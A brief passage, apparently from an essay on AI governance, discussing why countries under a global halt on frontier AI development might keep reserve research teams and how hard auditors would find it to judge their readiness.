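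Some governments would want to keep a team anyway. Scher and colleagues expect that countries might eventually end the halt and start a cautious, globally monitored project, which would need experienced staff. Each country might also want a team in reserve in case a rival cheated, as the safeguards of 1963 kept American laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests. Foreign auditors could count the researchers and chips at a safety institute but would find it much harder to judge how quickly the researchers could return to building more capable models.
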